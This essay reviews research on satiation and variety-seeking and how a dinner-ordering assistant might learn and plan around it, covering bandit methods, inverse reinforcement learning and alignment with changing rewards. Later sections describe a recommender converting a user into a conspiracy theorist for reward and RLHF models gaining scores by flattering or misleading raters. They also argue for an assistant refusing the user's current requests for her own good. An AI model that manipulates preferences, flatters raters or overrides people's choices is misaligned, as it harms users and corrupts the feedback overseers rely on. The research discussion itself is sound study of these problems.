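Baucells and Sarin illustrate how much utility people can lose by considering only the current period, using ten successive choices between two goods. Good A is attractive but satiating, and good B is less attractive but always worth the same to someone who has not formed a habit of A. In the second period, A is worth 0.42 and B, after allowing for the habit, is worth 0.29, so a person who considers only that period chooses A. But choosing B would raise the value of A in the third period from 0.39 to 0.54. Choosing A every time gives her a total utility of 3.91, compared with 4.16 for the best plan and 4.12 for alternating between the goods for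 most of the ten periods. This calculation comes from a model and does not show that people choose this way, but it suggests that the loss can be modest, about 6% here, and that a simple rule can recover most of it.

Narrow bracketing offers another interpretation of Simonson's result. Baucells and Sarin treat choosing several items at once as the broader view, because it makes people notice how one choice affects the next. On this interpretation, people who choose one item at a time mistakenly repeat their favourite too often. If time contraction explains the result, the people who choose several items at once are the ones making a mistake.

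The length of the gap should determine which is right. When the woman plans dinners for consecutive evenings, half of her satiation carries over, so looking ahead helps her. Less than 1% carries over between dinners a week apart, so any salad she orders for variety replaces a pizza she would have enjoyed more.

### Wanting and liking

Choices show what a person wants rather than how much she enjoys it. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but not always.

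In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats to expect a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth whenever a lever appeared. The rats disliked the water and turned away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were short of salt, a condition they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted salt again. They now wanted the salty water, although it had been unpleasant every time they had tasted it.

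The experiment shows that an animal's bodily state can change what it wants without any new experience of enjoying it. But the subjects were rats, and a severe shortage of salt is very different from being tired of pizza. In people, imagined eating seems to reduce wanting more than liking, which is a milder separation of the two.

If wanting and enjoyment separate, the woman's orders could mislead the assistant in either direction. It will overestimate her satiation if she stops wanting pizza before she stops enjoying it, and underestimate it if she keeps ordering pizza out of habit after the pleasure has faded.

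### Good reasons for variety

People may also choose variety for the memories it will give them. Galak and colleagues note that Ratner's participants enjoyed repeating a preferred option more than variety, yet their memories suggested the opposite. Someone who visits five restaurants on holiday might have enjoyed her evenings more if she had kept returning to the best one, but she may prefer to remember five. If she cares about that memory, her choice is not a mistake, and ratings of each meal don't measure everything she values.

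Variety also provides information. An unfamiliar dish may be worth trying even if it will probably be worse than pizza, because she can order it again if it turns out to be better. The students in the classical music experiment heard short fragments of every piece before choosing. This would have reduced the value of exploring, though a fragment does not reveal everything about a piece.

The laboratory effects are also fairly small. In the music experiment, students who chose in advance picked 7.24 different pieces on average, compared with 6.67 for those who chose as they went, with the gap and no-gap sessions combined. For the photographs, the evidence that the bias depended on the gap was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.098). The music experiment replicated the basic bias, but 70 students are too few to estimate its size precisely. Galak and colleagues also expect no bias where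 someone has a strong favourite or a firm habit. A designer who assumed that everyone chooses too much variety would introduce a new error for people who do not.

### What ratings and memories measure

Researchers usually check whether someone chose or forecast well by asking how much she enjoyed the result. Ratings given during the meal are the closest of the four kinds of evidence to satiation itself, but they have faults too.

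People may use a scale differently once their circumstances have changed. In a 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people without the illness predicted 0.39. The patients might have meant something else by 0.56, but according to Loewenstein and colleagues, later researchers made the scales more precise and found that the gap grew, which counts against this explanation in the medical case. The woman's ratings could still drift if, after a month of good pizza, she came to reserve a 3 for something exceptional.

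Asking for ratings may also change the experience. Rating every slice, like counting swallows, could make the woman satiate faster. Rating each dinner as a whole would probably change her experience less, but it would not show what happened during the meal.

Baucells and Sarin cite research in which people looking back on an experience judge it mainly by its best and last moments. After a week of daily pizza, the woman's true average enjoyment would be 0.13. If she remembered the average of her best and last dinners, she would report 1.03. She could therefore give the assistant a favourable review of a week she had barely enjoyed. Her memory may still help the assistant predict whether she would agree to another such week.

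A choice shows what she wants when she makes it, given how far ahead she is looking. A forecast shows what she believes about her future enjoyment, and that belief depends on her state when the assistant asks. A program that treats all four as measures of the same quantity will mistake differences in what they measure for contradictions.

### How the errors affect a learned satiation rate

The errors bias a learner in different directions, depending on how it collects data. The table assumes the learner takes the woman's answers and orders at face value.

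| Evidence | Source of error | Effect on learned satiation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made when she has not had the dish lately | Projection bias | Too weak |
| Forecasts made just after eating the dish | Projection bias | Too lasting |
| Orders placed together for widely spaced meals | Time contraction | Too lasting |
| Orders placed one meal at a time | Narrow bracketing | Too weak, if the learner assumes that she plans ahead |
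| Variety chosen for memories or information | Motives other than satiation | Too strong |
| A fast pace that she sets herself | Underestimating pauses | Too weak or too lasting |

With a π of 0.4, the woman's fresh forecasts for three pizzas in a row were 3, 1.8 and 1.2. The learner would correctly infer from the ratio of the drops that ρ is 0.5, but it would estimate λ, the loss per unit of satiation, at 2.4 instead of 4, because fresh forecasts multiply λ by 1 − π. The error would do little harm here, since the four-day cycle of pizza, salad, pizza, soup beats both alternating pizza with salad and rotating all three dishes with either value of λ.

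Forecasts she makes just after eating pizza are more damaging. She expects only about 1.4 from pizza, no matter how far ahead the assistant asks about, because she includes part of her present satiation in every forecast. She correctly expects 2 from salad. The learner could then conclude that she likes salad more than pizza, which is false on any evening when she has had neither lately.

Time contraction causes a different error. Suppose she orders dinner for the next two Fridays and imagines the second as if it came a day after the first. She expects a second pizza to be worth 1, so she chooses salad, but the pizza would have been worth 2.97. If the learner is given the true λ of 4 and models her as planning correctly, it can explain the salad only if at least a quarter of her satiation lasts a week, which requires a daily ρ of at least 0.82. It would then predict that a weekly pizza would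 be worth at most 1.67 to her in the long run, and might stop ordering one.

Suppose instead that her satiation is mild (λ = 1) and she brackets narrowly, considering only tonight's meal, so she always orders pizza. A learner that assumes she plans ahead would conclude that λ is at most 0.5, underestimating her satiation by at least half, because at any higher value an occasional salad would improve her meals overall by making later pizzas better.

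A fast pace is harder to interpret. If the learner assumes that she paces herself well, it must conclude that she would gain little by waiting. She may hardly satiate, or she may recover so slowly that a short break makes no difference. She should get more pizza in the first case and less in the second.

These errors will not reliably cancel, because the mix depends on when the program asks and how far ahead she is choosing. The assistant should record both, along with her recent meals. It can also compare her forecasts with her later ratings. Suppose she has not had pizza lately and would rate it 3 now. She forecasts a rating of 1.8 for a second pizza tomorrow, then rates that pizza 1. Her rating fell by 2 and her forecast was too high by 0.8, which gives a π of 0.4. The assistant could use this value to correct her later forecasts, although it would need many such pairs of forecasts and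 ratings to separate a steady bias from ordinary error.

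## How can satiation be learned from behaviour?

To plan around satiation, the assistant needs three numbers for each dish: the woman's fresh enjoyment b, the loss λ for each unit of satiation, and the retention factor ρ. Methods from several fields estimate these numbers or something close to them, but they use different data and do not all estimate the same quantities.

| Method | What it observes | What it assumes | What it returns |
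|---|---|---|---|
| Demand model | Purchases, amounts and prices | People buy what they value most, apart from random variation | The value of a first unit, and how fast further units lose value |
| Bandit | A reward for each item the system picks | A rule that links the reward to earlier picks | A plan, and often the numbers in the rule |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Actions, without rewards | The actor mostly chooses well by some reward, which may change | One or more reward functions, and when each applies |
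| Trajectory reward model | Ratings or comparisons of whole sequences | The examples cover the patterns that matter | A score for any new sequence |

### Demand models

In 1982, the marketing researcher Leigh McAlister proposed a dynamic attribute satiation model, in which people tire of a product's attributes, such as sweetness or saltiness, and not of the product as such. For each attribute, a person carries an inventory, a running total of past consumption in which older consumption counts for less. People also have an ideal level of each attribute, and they prefer the product that would bring their inventories closest to those levels:

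value of a product = −[w₁(ideal₁ − I₁ − a₁)² + w₂(ideal₂ − I₂ − a₂)² + …]

Here I₁ is the person's inventory of the first attribute, a₁ is the amount of it in the product, and w₁ is how much that attribute matters to them. An inventory works like a satiation level, and the ideal levels work like the set points in a homeostatic reward.

Because dishes share attributes, eating one can reduce a person's enjoyment of another. Suppose the woman last night ate a calzone that had 0.8 times as much cheese and tomato as a pizza. Tonight's pizza is still worth 3 to her if each dish has its own satiation level, but if the two dishes share one level, that level is now 0.4 and the pizza is worth 1.4. If the assistant knows the ingredients of a dish she has never ordered, it could also predict how she would respond to it.

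The difficulty is choosing the attributes, because the ones that matter differ between foods. A list that works for yogurt may fail for bread.

Most choice models describe people picking a single option. Chandra Bhat's multiple discrete-continuous model, which he introduced in 2005, describes how much of several things a person takes on one occasion, such as how someone divides a free Saturday between television, sport and friends. In a simple version, the first small amount of a good has a marginal value of ψ. After the person has taken an amount x, the marginal value has fallen to

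ψ / (1 + x/θ)

where a smaller θ means a faster fall. The person keeps adding whichever good has the highest marginal value until the budget runs out.

Suppose pizza has ψ = 3, salad has ψ = 2, both have θ = 1, and they cost the same per portion. With a budget of half a portion, the woman buys only pizza, because its marginal value doesn't fall to 2 until she has bought half a portion. With a budget of four portions, she buys 2.6 of pizza and 1.4 of salad. A researcher can therefore use the amounts she buys to work out how quickly pizza loses its value, which they couldn't do if they knew only that she likes pizza best.

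Researchers who use this model call θ a satiation parameter, but it describes diminishing marginal utility within one occasion. At the shopper's next purchase, marginal utility starts again from ψ. To estimate ρ, a researcher would have to let ψ depend on the shopper's earlier purchases, and would need a record of the same person over many occasions. Even then, the researcher would need other evidence to rule out rival explanations for variety, such as two people sharing an account.

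### Rebounding bandits

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks one of several items and sees a reward only for the item it picked. In the classical version, each item has a fixed average reward. Legi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, instead let an item's reward fall with use and recover with rest:

reward = b − λy

next y = ρ(y + pull) + noise

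Here "pull" is 1 if the system picks the item and 0 otherwise. Without the noise, this is exactly the dinner problem. The noise represents incidental influences on satiation. Because it affects the satiation level itself, a disturbance tonight fades over the next few days instead of vanishing at once.

The assistant never sees y directly. When the woman rates a pizza, the assistant can subtract her rating from b to find λy for pizza that evening, but it learns nothing about salad. Between servings, the noise moves every level unobserved. Legi and colleagues therefore summarize what the system knows about each item in two numbers: the loss x that it observed at the last serving, and the number of steps n since then. The expected reward is

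b − ρⁿx − λρⁿ

where the second term is what remains of her satiation before that serving and the third is what remains of the serving itself. If she rated her last pizza 1 and ate it three days ago, then x = 2, and the next pizza should be worth 3 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 2.25. If the nightly noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 units of satiation, her actual rating will typically differ from this by about 0.46.

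The simplest policy, called the greedy policy, picks whichever item has the highest expected reward now. Legi and colleagues prove that it is optimal when all the items have the same b, λ and ρ and there is no noise. In that case it rotates through the items, which the system can do without knowing the three numbers. Repeating a dish reduces her enjoyment less when the servings are further apart, so the best plan spaces them as widely as possible.

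Legi and colleagues use two items to show that the greedy policy can pick a favourite too soon when items differ. In dinner terms, suppose fresh pizza is worth 2.875 and fresh salad 2, satiation is mild (λ = 1, ρ = 0.5), and the plan covers four evenings.

| Evening | Greedy plan | Enjoyment | Better plan | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pizza | 2.875 | Pizza | 2.875 |
| 2 | Pizza | 2.375 | Pizza | 2.375 |
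| 3 | Pizza | 2.125 | Salad | 2 |
| 4 | Salad | 2 | Pizza | 2.5 |
| Total | | 9.375 | | 9.75 |

On the third evening, pizza is still slightly better than salad, so the greedy policy chooses it. Waiting one more evening to serve pizza would make the third dinner 0.125 worse for her and the fourth 0.5 better.

How much this matters depends on how strong the satiation is. In the running example, with λ = 4, the greedy policy settles into a six-day cycle of three pizzas, two salads and a soup, and averages 1.42 a day, compared with 1.45 for the best four-day cycle. With λ = 1, the same policy serves pizza every day and averages 2, while two pizzas followed by a salad would average 2.24.

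A system can avoid the mistake by planning several steps at a time. In a simulation with five items and 30 steps, Legi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to compute the best plan for the whole period. Planning in windows of up to 15 steps took less than two seconds and earned a similar total.

### Explore, estimate, plan

If the system doesn't know b, λ and ρ, it has to estimate them first. Legi and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Estimate-Plan, which begins by serving each item many times in a row. The first serving gives b, because the algorithm assumes that the person starts with no satiation. After that, each loss depends on the previous one:

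next loss = ρ × (this loss) + λρ + noise

This is the equation of a straight line, so the algorithm can plot each loss against the one before it and fit a line by least squares. The slope is ρ, and dividing the intercept by the slope gives λ. If the woman rates four pizzas in a row 3, 1, 0 and −0.5, her losses are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5. Plotted this way, they lie on a line with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 2, so ρ = 0.5 and λ = 4. The algorithm then plans with these estimates, one window at a time.

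With noise, the errors in the estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of repeats, so halving the error takes four times as many pizzas. Legi and colleagues set the length of the exploration phase at roughly T^(2/3) for a horizon of T steps. They prove that the algorithm's regret, the reward it loses compared with a benchmark plan, grows at about the same rate. The average loss per day therefore shrinks slowly as the horizon lengthens, halving when the horizon is eight times as long.

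The assumption about the first serving can lead to wrong estimates, because ratings alone cannot separate b from λ when the starting satiation is unknown. If the woman had bought herself a pizza the evening before the trial began, the algorithm would estimate ρ correctly but infer that b = 1 and λ = 2, and so rank fresh pizza no higher than soup.

Legi and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulations, with five items and horizons of 60 to 400 steps. The errors and the regret grew or shrank at about the predicted rates. But the simulated rewards followed the model's own equations, so the tests show that the algorithm can recover satiation of this form but not that people's satiation has this form. The model also gives each item a separate satiation level, so it can't capture Legi and colleagues' example of a diner who has had too much pizza at one pizzeria and would probably avoid another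 one too.

### Other rules for recovery

*A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) makes a different assumption about what the system has to remember. For each item, the model records only how many times in a row the system has just picked it or, if the system has stopped, how long ago. The reward can be almost any function of that number, as long as it stays between fixed limits and doesn't rise as the system repeats the item.

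This freedom lets the model describe rhythms that the rebounding bandit can't, such as a dish that someone enjoys most every seventh day. But once a run has ended, its length no longer affects later rewards in the model. In the running example, if the woman skips pizza for one evening, her next pizza is worth 2 if she had eaten one before the break and 1.25 if she had eaten three in a row. In the last-switch model, both must have the same value.

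The greedy policy can do much worse here. Laforgue and colleagues describe one item that gives a reward of 1 after any break and a tiny reward when repeated, and a second item that always gives 0. The greedy policy keeps repeating the first item because the tiny reward is still more than 0. If the tiny reward is 0.01, this policy collects about 2 over 100 steps, while alternating the two items collects 50. Choosing the second item helps because it gives the first time to recover. A dinner assistant would face a similar choice if the alternative to another pizza were an evening with no delivery.

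Finding the best plan in this model is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But Laforgue and colleagues prove that repeating a fixed block of d steps can come close to the best plan. With three items and rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the best block's average reward falls short by at most 5/d, so a 50-step block can lose as little as 0.1 per step or less. Their algorithm learns such a block from experience. In a simple simulation, it beat a greedy policy that was given the true rewards.

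Neither model lets a calzone spoil a pizza. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, study a model that does. It has a hidden state x, which is a list of numbers, and two equations:

next x = Ax + Bu + noise

reward = u·Cx + noise

The vector u describes the system's choice. The matrix B determines how each choice changes the hidden state x, A determines how the state fades and how its parts affect one another, and C determines how the state affects the reward for each choice. If one number in x represented how much cheese a person had eaten recently, both pizza and calzone could raise it, and both could lose value when it was high. This is close to McAlister's idea, except that the program estimates the connections from rewards, so nobody has to name the attributes.

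The drawback is that the program has to estimate many more numbers. If u has p components and the program keeps track of the last m steps, there are p²m of them. For 20 dishes and a week of memory, that is 2,800, compared with 60 if each dish has only its own b, λ and ρ.

An earlier method for the same model explores at random first and then commits to a plan, and its regret grows as T^(2/3). The method of Hwang and colleagues instead works in blocks and updates its estimates after each one. It then chooses the next block with the highest plausible reward, which leads it to try promising sequences whose rewards are still uncertain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows only as √T, so a horizon four times as long halves the average daily loss. The proof assumes that the program can always find the best-scoring block exactly. In one of their simulations, a block has 44 steps with 8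 possible actions at each, and they leave a fast way of searching such blocks to later work. Their method collected more reward than the earlier one on both of the artificial problems they tested.

None of the papers that propose these three bandit methods tests its method on people. A trial with people would also have to replace the reward with something a real system can observe. A delivery service might get ratings for some dinners, but for most it would know only that the customer ordered the meal and perhaps that they finished it.

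### Rewards that change while an animal acts

Inverse reinforcement learning works from actions alone, so it needs no ratings. Several research groups have used it to study changing wants in mice, using data from the same experiment. Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published that experiment in 2021 as *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Mice moved freely for seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had a water port. Ten of the mice were short of water and ten were not.

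With a single fixed reward, a mouse that runs to the water and later returns to the entrance looks as if it always likes both places to some degree. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward vary over time. Their method learns a few "goal maps", each of which gives a reward to every location, and adds them together with weights that drift gradually:

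reward at time t = w₁(t) × map₁ + w₂(t) × map₂ + …

As a mouse drinks, the weight on a water map could fall while the weight on a home map rises.

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2024) replace the gradual drift with sudden switches. At each moment the mouse has one of a few intentions, each with its own reward function, and it switches between them with fixed probabilities. The method alternates between estimating which intention was active at each moment, given the current reward functions, and re-estimating the reward functions, given those intentions.

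For the water-restricted mice, two intentions fitted best. Under the one Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty", the mouse took the shortest path to the water. Under the one they call "tired", it went back to the entrance and stayed there. The thirsty intention was very likely at the start of a run and later gave way to the tired one, and mice rarely switched back. For the mice with plenty of water, the inferred intentions were "exploring" and "tired". This comparison is the best support for the "thirsty" label, since the two groups ran in the same maze but differed in their access to water.

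The decline in thirst looks like satiation, but the model can't represent satiation building up, because its switching probabilities don't depend on how much a mouse has drunk. In the model, a thirsty mouse is as likely to become tired after one drink as after twenty. The port in the maze gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that left after drinking might have had enough, or might have learned that the port would stay dry for a while. Experimenters could separate these explanations by varying the size of each drink while keeping the waiting time fixed.

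Zhu and colleagues predicted the mice's moves better than the gradual method did, and they conclude that intentions change in steps. In their simulated test, however, their method did better even when both methods used a single fixed reward, so it was probably also better at solving for the reward, which may explain part of its advantage. Behaviour can also change abruptly when wants change gradually. The woman's appetite for pizza recovers a little every day, but her order changes all at once on the evening when pizza overtakes salad. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) returns to gradual change, describing behaviour as a blend of reusable patterns whose weights vary smoothly.

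Later methods let the switches depend on the past. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, a method whose rewards can depend on both recent history and the present location. It stores that history by enlarging the state, which soon takes a lot of computation. If the state includes the last two locations in the maze, 127 states become 16,129.

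Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid the enlarged state by using a recurrent network, which processes one step at a time and updates a compact summary of everything so far. The network outputs the probability of each intention, and each intention has its own reward function. They first tested it on a simulated agent that kept running into barriers. Each collision increased a hidden counter and made the agent more likely to give up and go home. The network's estimates followed the counter, although the counter was not among its inputs. A satiation level is a similar hidden quantity, except that it also fades.

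The model divided the behaviour of the water-restricted mice into three intentions, which Sheng and colleagues call water, home and explore. SWIRL had produced similar ones. The new model gave a typical probability of 52% to each move a mouse actually made, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 42% for a version of the new model with a single intention. Predictions kept improving with up to six intentions, but Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains were smaller from the fourth onwards and because three allowed a direct comparison with SWIRL. Water accounts for only part of the behaviour. According to *Mice in a labyrinth*, exploration took up 90% of the animals' time in the maze and continued long after they had mastered the route.

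These methods return a set of reward functions and the times at which each was active. For the dinner assistant, that might be a "wants pizza" function and a "wants something else" function. The output would not include λ or ρ, so the assistant couldn't use it to work out the value of a schedule she has never tried. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers something closer to a rule. Its method looks for a reward machine, a small diagram of states in which events move the machine between states and the reward depends on the current state. A machine for pizza might have the states "fresh", "one day after" and "two days after".

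Sheng and colleagues also applied their model to recordings of people steering robot arms. It divided the recordings into phases of a task, such as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments, but nobody in them was getting tired of anything. Research on recommender systems offers a closer human counterpart to the mouse models. In 2015, Komal Kapoor and colleagues proposed that users move between being keen on an item and being bored with it. Like the mouse models, this describes when a want is present but not how strong it is.

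### Reward models that read a whole sequence

A designer who doesn't want to choose a formula for satiation can train a network to score entire sequences of dinners. The network might be recurrent, or a transformer, which can use information from any earlier step. The training data are ratings of whole weeks, or answers about which of two sequences the woman would prefer.

Memory helps a model distinguish sequences that contain the same meals in a different order. If she starts fresh, "pizza, salad, pizza" is worth 7 to her and "pizza, pizza, salad" is worth 6. A model with a fixed reward for each dish must give both sequences the same score, but a model that takes the whole sequence as input can learn the difference. It can also learn the effects of factors that nobody wrote into a formula, such as company or the name of the dish, if the record includes them.

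Comparisons can in principle reveal ρ. The difference of 1 arises because the second pizza comes two days after the first instead of one. Delaying the second pizza by another day, as in "pizza, salad, soup, pizza" instead of "pizza, salad, pizza, soup", adds another 0.5. The ratio of the second gain to the first is ρ. But each answer shows only which sequence she prefers, so we have to infer the size of a gain from how consistently she chooses. Under the standard choice formula with β = 1, she would pick the better sequence 73% of the time in the first comparison and 62% in the second. After 100 answers to each question, the estimate of ρ would have a standard error of about 0.23. Her answers would also be forecasts, so they would be subject to forecasting biases.

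A general network needs far more data than this because it has to learn the whole pattern of decline and recovery, not just one number. Sheng and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, with about 50,000 adjustable parameters, on 238 runs of 500 steps each. A customer who orders one dinner a day would take more than 300 years to produce that many steps.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit with a simpler kind of memory. In a second experiment, mice chose between two water spouts, and the experimenters occasionally changed which spout gave water. The model's state was the mouse's last few choices and their results. Predictions on new data improved as the memory grew to three trials. They then got worse because each additional trial multiplies the number of possible histories by four, and 64 sessions from nine mice provided too few examples of each longer history to learn from.

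A network also learns only about gaps that occur in its data. If every training sequence lasts a week, the data don't show the effect of a month without pizza, so the network's score for such a plan is an untested extrapolation. The formula b − λy extends to any gap. Its predictions may also be wrong, but a designer can see the assumptions behind them and check them against a single dinner after a holiday. A sensible compromise would be to use the formula for amounts and dates and train a network to learn only the corrections, such as the effect of company.

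### Separating b, λ and ρ

People who need very different menus can produce identical records of behaviour, and no method can use those records to tell them apart. For example, three people might each eat pizza every second day and rate it 1.67 every time.

| b | λ | ρ | Every second day | Every day | Once a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.67 | −1 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.99 |
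| 2.63 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.29 | 2.54 |

The first person, the woman in the running example, should never have pizza daily, while the second would still enjoy it. More ratings at the same interval would only repeat the 1.67. To separate the three numbers, the assistant has to see her enjoyment at three or more levels of satiation, so it must serve the dish again before she has recovered and vary the gaps between servings. Baucells and Zhao's method of measuring the parameters from consumption rates also works only if her consumption varies.

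Repeating the same meal reveals how she satiates, but she doesn't enjoy the repetition. For a plan that covers a year, Explore-Estimate-Plan would explore for about 51 evenings, serving 17 pizzas in a row, then 17 salads, then 17 soups. Her enjoyment over those evenings would total about −78, whereas the best menu would have given her about 74. The difference of 152 is more than a quarter of all the enjoyment that the best menu could give her in a year, and a real person would presumably cancel the service before the exploration ended.

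Legi and colleagues also consider exploring by rotating the items, which is much more pleasant but less informative. If the woman has pizza every third day, her first three ratings are 3, 2.5 and 2.44, so they fall by 0.5 and then by 0.06. ρ is the cube root of the second fall divided by the first. If the third rating is 0.1 too low, the estimate of ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.69. If it is 0.1 too high, her enjoyment seems to have risen, and there is no sensible estimate. With three pizzas in a row, the same errors would move the estimate only to 0.55 or 0.45.

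Varying the gaps between repeats sacrifices less enjoyment. Suppose she has pizza on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, with a salad on Tuesday. Her pizza ratings are 3, 2 and 0.5, and only one set of values with ρ below 1 fits them: b = 3, λ = 4 and ρ = 0.5. The four dinners total 7.5, compared with 6 for three pizzas in a row followed by a salad and 8.5 for the best four dinners. The varied schedule therefore falls short of the best by 1 instead of 2.5. The estimate of ρ is also about as reliable, since an error of 0.1 in any one rating moves it by no more than about 0.1 under either schedule. The straight-line fit in Explore-Estimate-Plan requires equal gaps, because the slope depends on the length of the gap. Legi and colleagues point out that a maximum likelihood fit could handle unequal gaps, although it is hard to prove how much data it would need.

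How much repetition is worthwhile depends on how much the assistant could improve her meals with what it learns. In the running example, rotating pizza, salad and soup requires no estimates and averages 1.43 a day. The best menu averages 1.45, so perfect knowledge of λ and ρ would gain her about 8 over a year, far less than she would lose over 51 evenings of exploration. But if she never tired of any of the three dishes, the rotation would average 2 and pizza every day would average 3, a difference of 365 over the year. Serving pizza twice in a row would risk only one slightly disappointing dinner and give strong evidence of which case applies, because the second pizza would be worth 1 to her in the first case and 3 in the second.

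## What should a system do when it can fill or alter a person's wants?

Even if the assistant models the woman's satiation correctly, and can therefore predict how tonight's dinner will change what she wants tomorrow, it still has to decide which of her judgements to follow when choosing a menu. She would value the same week of dinners differently at different times.

The table scores three menus for a week in the running example. Each of the middle columns scores all seven dinners by how much she values the dishes on a single evening. One uses the first Monday, when she has had none of the dishes lately, and the other uses the Monday after, when she is still partly satiated. The last column adds up how much she enjoys each dinner as she eats it.

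| Menu | Judged on the first Monday | Judged on the next Monday | Enjoyed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza every day | 21 | −6.8 | 0.9 |
| Five pizzas, then salad, then soup | 18 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Pizza, salad, pizza, soup, pizza, salad, pizza | 17 | 4.0 | 13.2 |

Each standard leads to a different menu. If the assistant goes by her first judgement, it chooses pizza every day, which is the mistake it made at first. Going by her judgement a week later, it would schedule the pizzas early, so that she has mostly recovered by the time she looks back. The varied menu gives her by far the most enjoyment, although it scores worst on the first Monday.

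### Fixed tastes and changing ones

Stigler and Becker (1977) treated all tastes as fixed. On their view, the woman's taste for pizza is the whole rule 3 − 4y, which is the same every evening, and only her satiation level y changes. Satiation then poses no special problem, and the assistant should include y in the state and maximize her total enjoyment. Similarly, a driver can plan fuel stops without supposing that an empty tank changes his tastes.

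Micah Carroll and colleagues examine harder cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a set of cognitive states θ to the ordinary model of states, actions and rewards. A cognitive state covers anything inside a person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Any of these functions can evaluate any step, even one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

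In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob values being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing them at 100 and going without them at −100. Before this change, Bob would never want the system to show him such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but afterward he would always want it to.

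Adding up a person's reward at each moment is the rule that gives the woman a varied menu. A system that follows the same rule and plans three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. If it plans only two steps ahead, it will leave him alone, because that scores 20 and converting him scores 0.

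Moving Bob's beliefs into the state doesn't help. We could say that he has always had a fixed taste for conspiracy theories that exposure brings out, but converting him would still earn more reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective they consider can be rewritten as an ordinary problem with a fixed reward function. In the rewritten problem, the state records the entire history, every reward is zero until the end, and the final reward is the objective's score for that history. A fixed reward function can therefore express any answer, good or bad, about whose judgement counts.

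If the woman judges her own satiation accurately, she will approve the same rule for ordering dinners whether she is fresh or sated, whereas Bob's two selves disagree about the rule itself. Carroll and colleagues also think that satiation should generally not count as a change of reward function, and they call it debatable whether someone who refuses a second breakfast has changed preferences at all. But they warn that current reward learning does not separate such temporary factors from preferences. A program that asked the woman only about "pizza" would learn two conflicting reward functions from her, a conflict it could have avoided by including her satiation in the state.

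### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose reward functions change.

| Objective | How it evaluates a plan | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at each step | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | By their function at the end | What they wanted before the change doesn't count |
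| Initial reward | By their function at the start | It can lock in early wants and make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the functions they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | By their function at each step, among policies that leave their natural course unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
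| Myopic reward | By their present function, one step ahead | It misses delayed harms and benefits |
| Privileged reward | By one function that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which self is right |
| ParetoUD | By all reachable functions, each of which must rate the plan at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Some existing systems come close to one of these objectives, though their designers didn't choose it. A recommender trained to maximize clicks over time roughly follows real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore receive a higher score if it flatters or misleads the rater.

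Another example in the paper suggests that no formula of this kind works everywhere, so a ninth objective would fail too. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an app can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob. Because the numbers in the two cases are exactly the same, anyone who shares that view has to rely on facts about conspiracy theories and exercise that are not in the numbers.

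*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, goes further and questions whether a single utility function can describe a person's values. Some options may be incomparable, such as living in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and living securely without political freedom. The paper also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A ranking of dishes therefore doesn't reveal whether the woman skips pizza for her health, for variety or to save it for Friday with friends.

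This objection is weaker for ordinary dinners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people will usually trade quality against cost. The assistant can reasonably score pizza and salad on one scale, but it would need much more justification to put her enjoyment of pizza on the same scale as her wish to remain the kind of person she is.

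### Withholding a pleasure

A system that plans over a sequence will sometimes refuse a person what she wants now. If the woman's satiation is mild (λ = 1), a cycle of two pizzas and a salad is better for her than pizza every day. But on salad evenings, pizza would be worth 2.14 to her and the salad 1.86, so she would ask for pizza if she considered only that dinner. An assistant that always agreed would leave her worse off over time.

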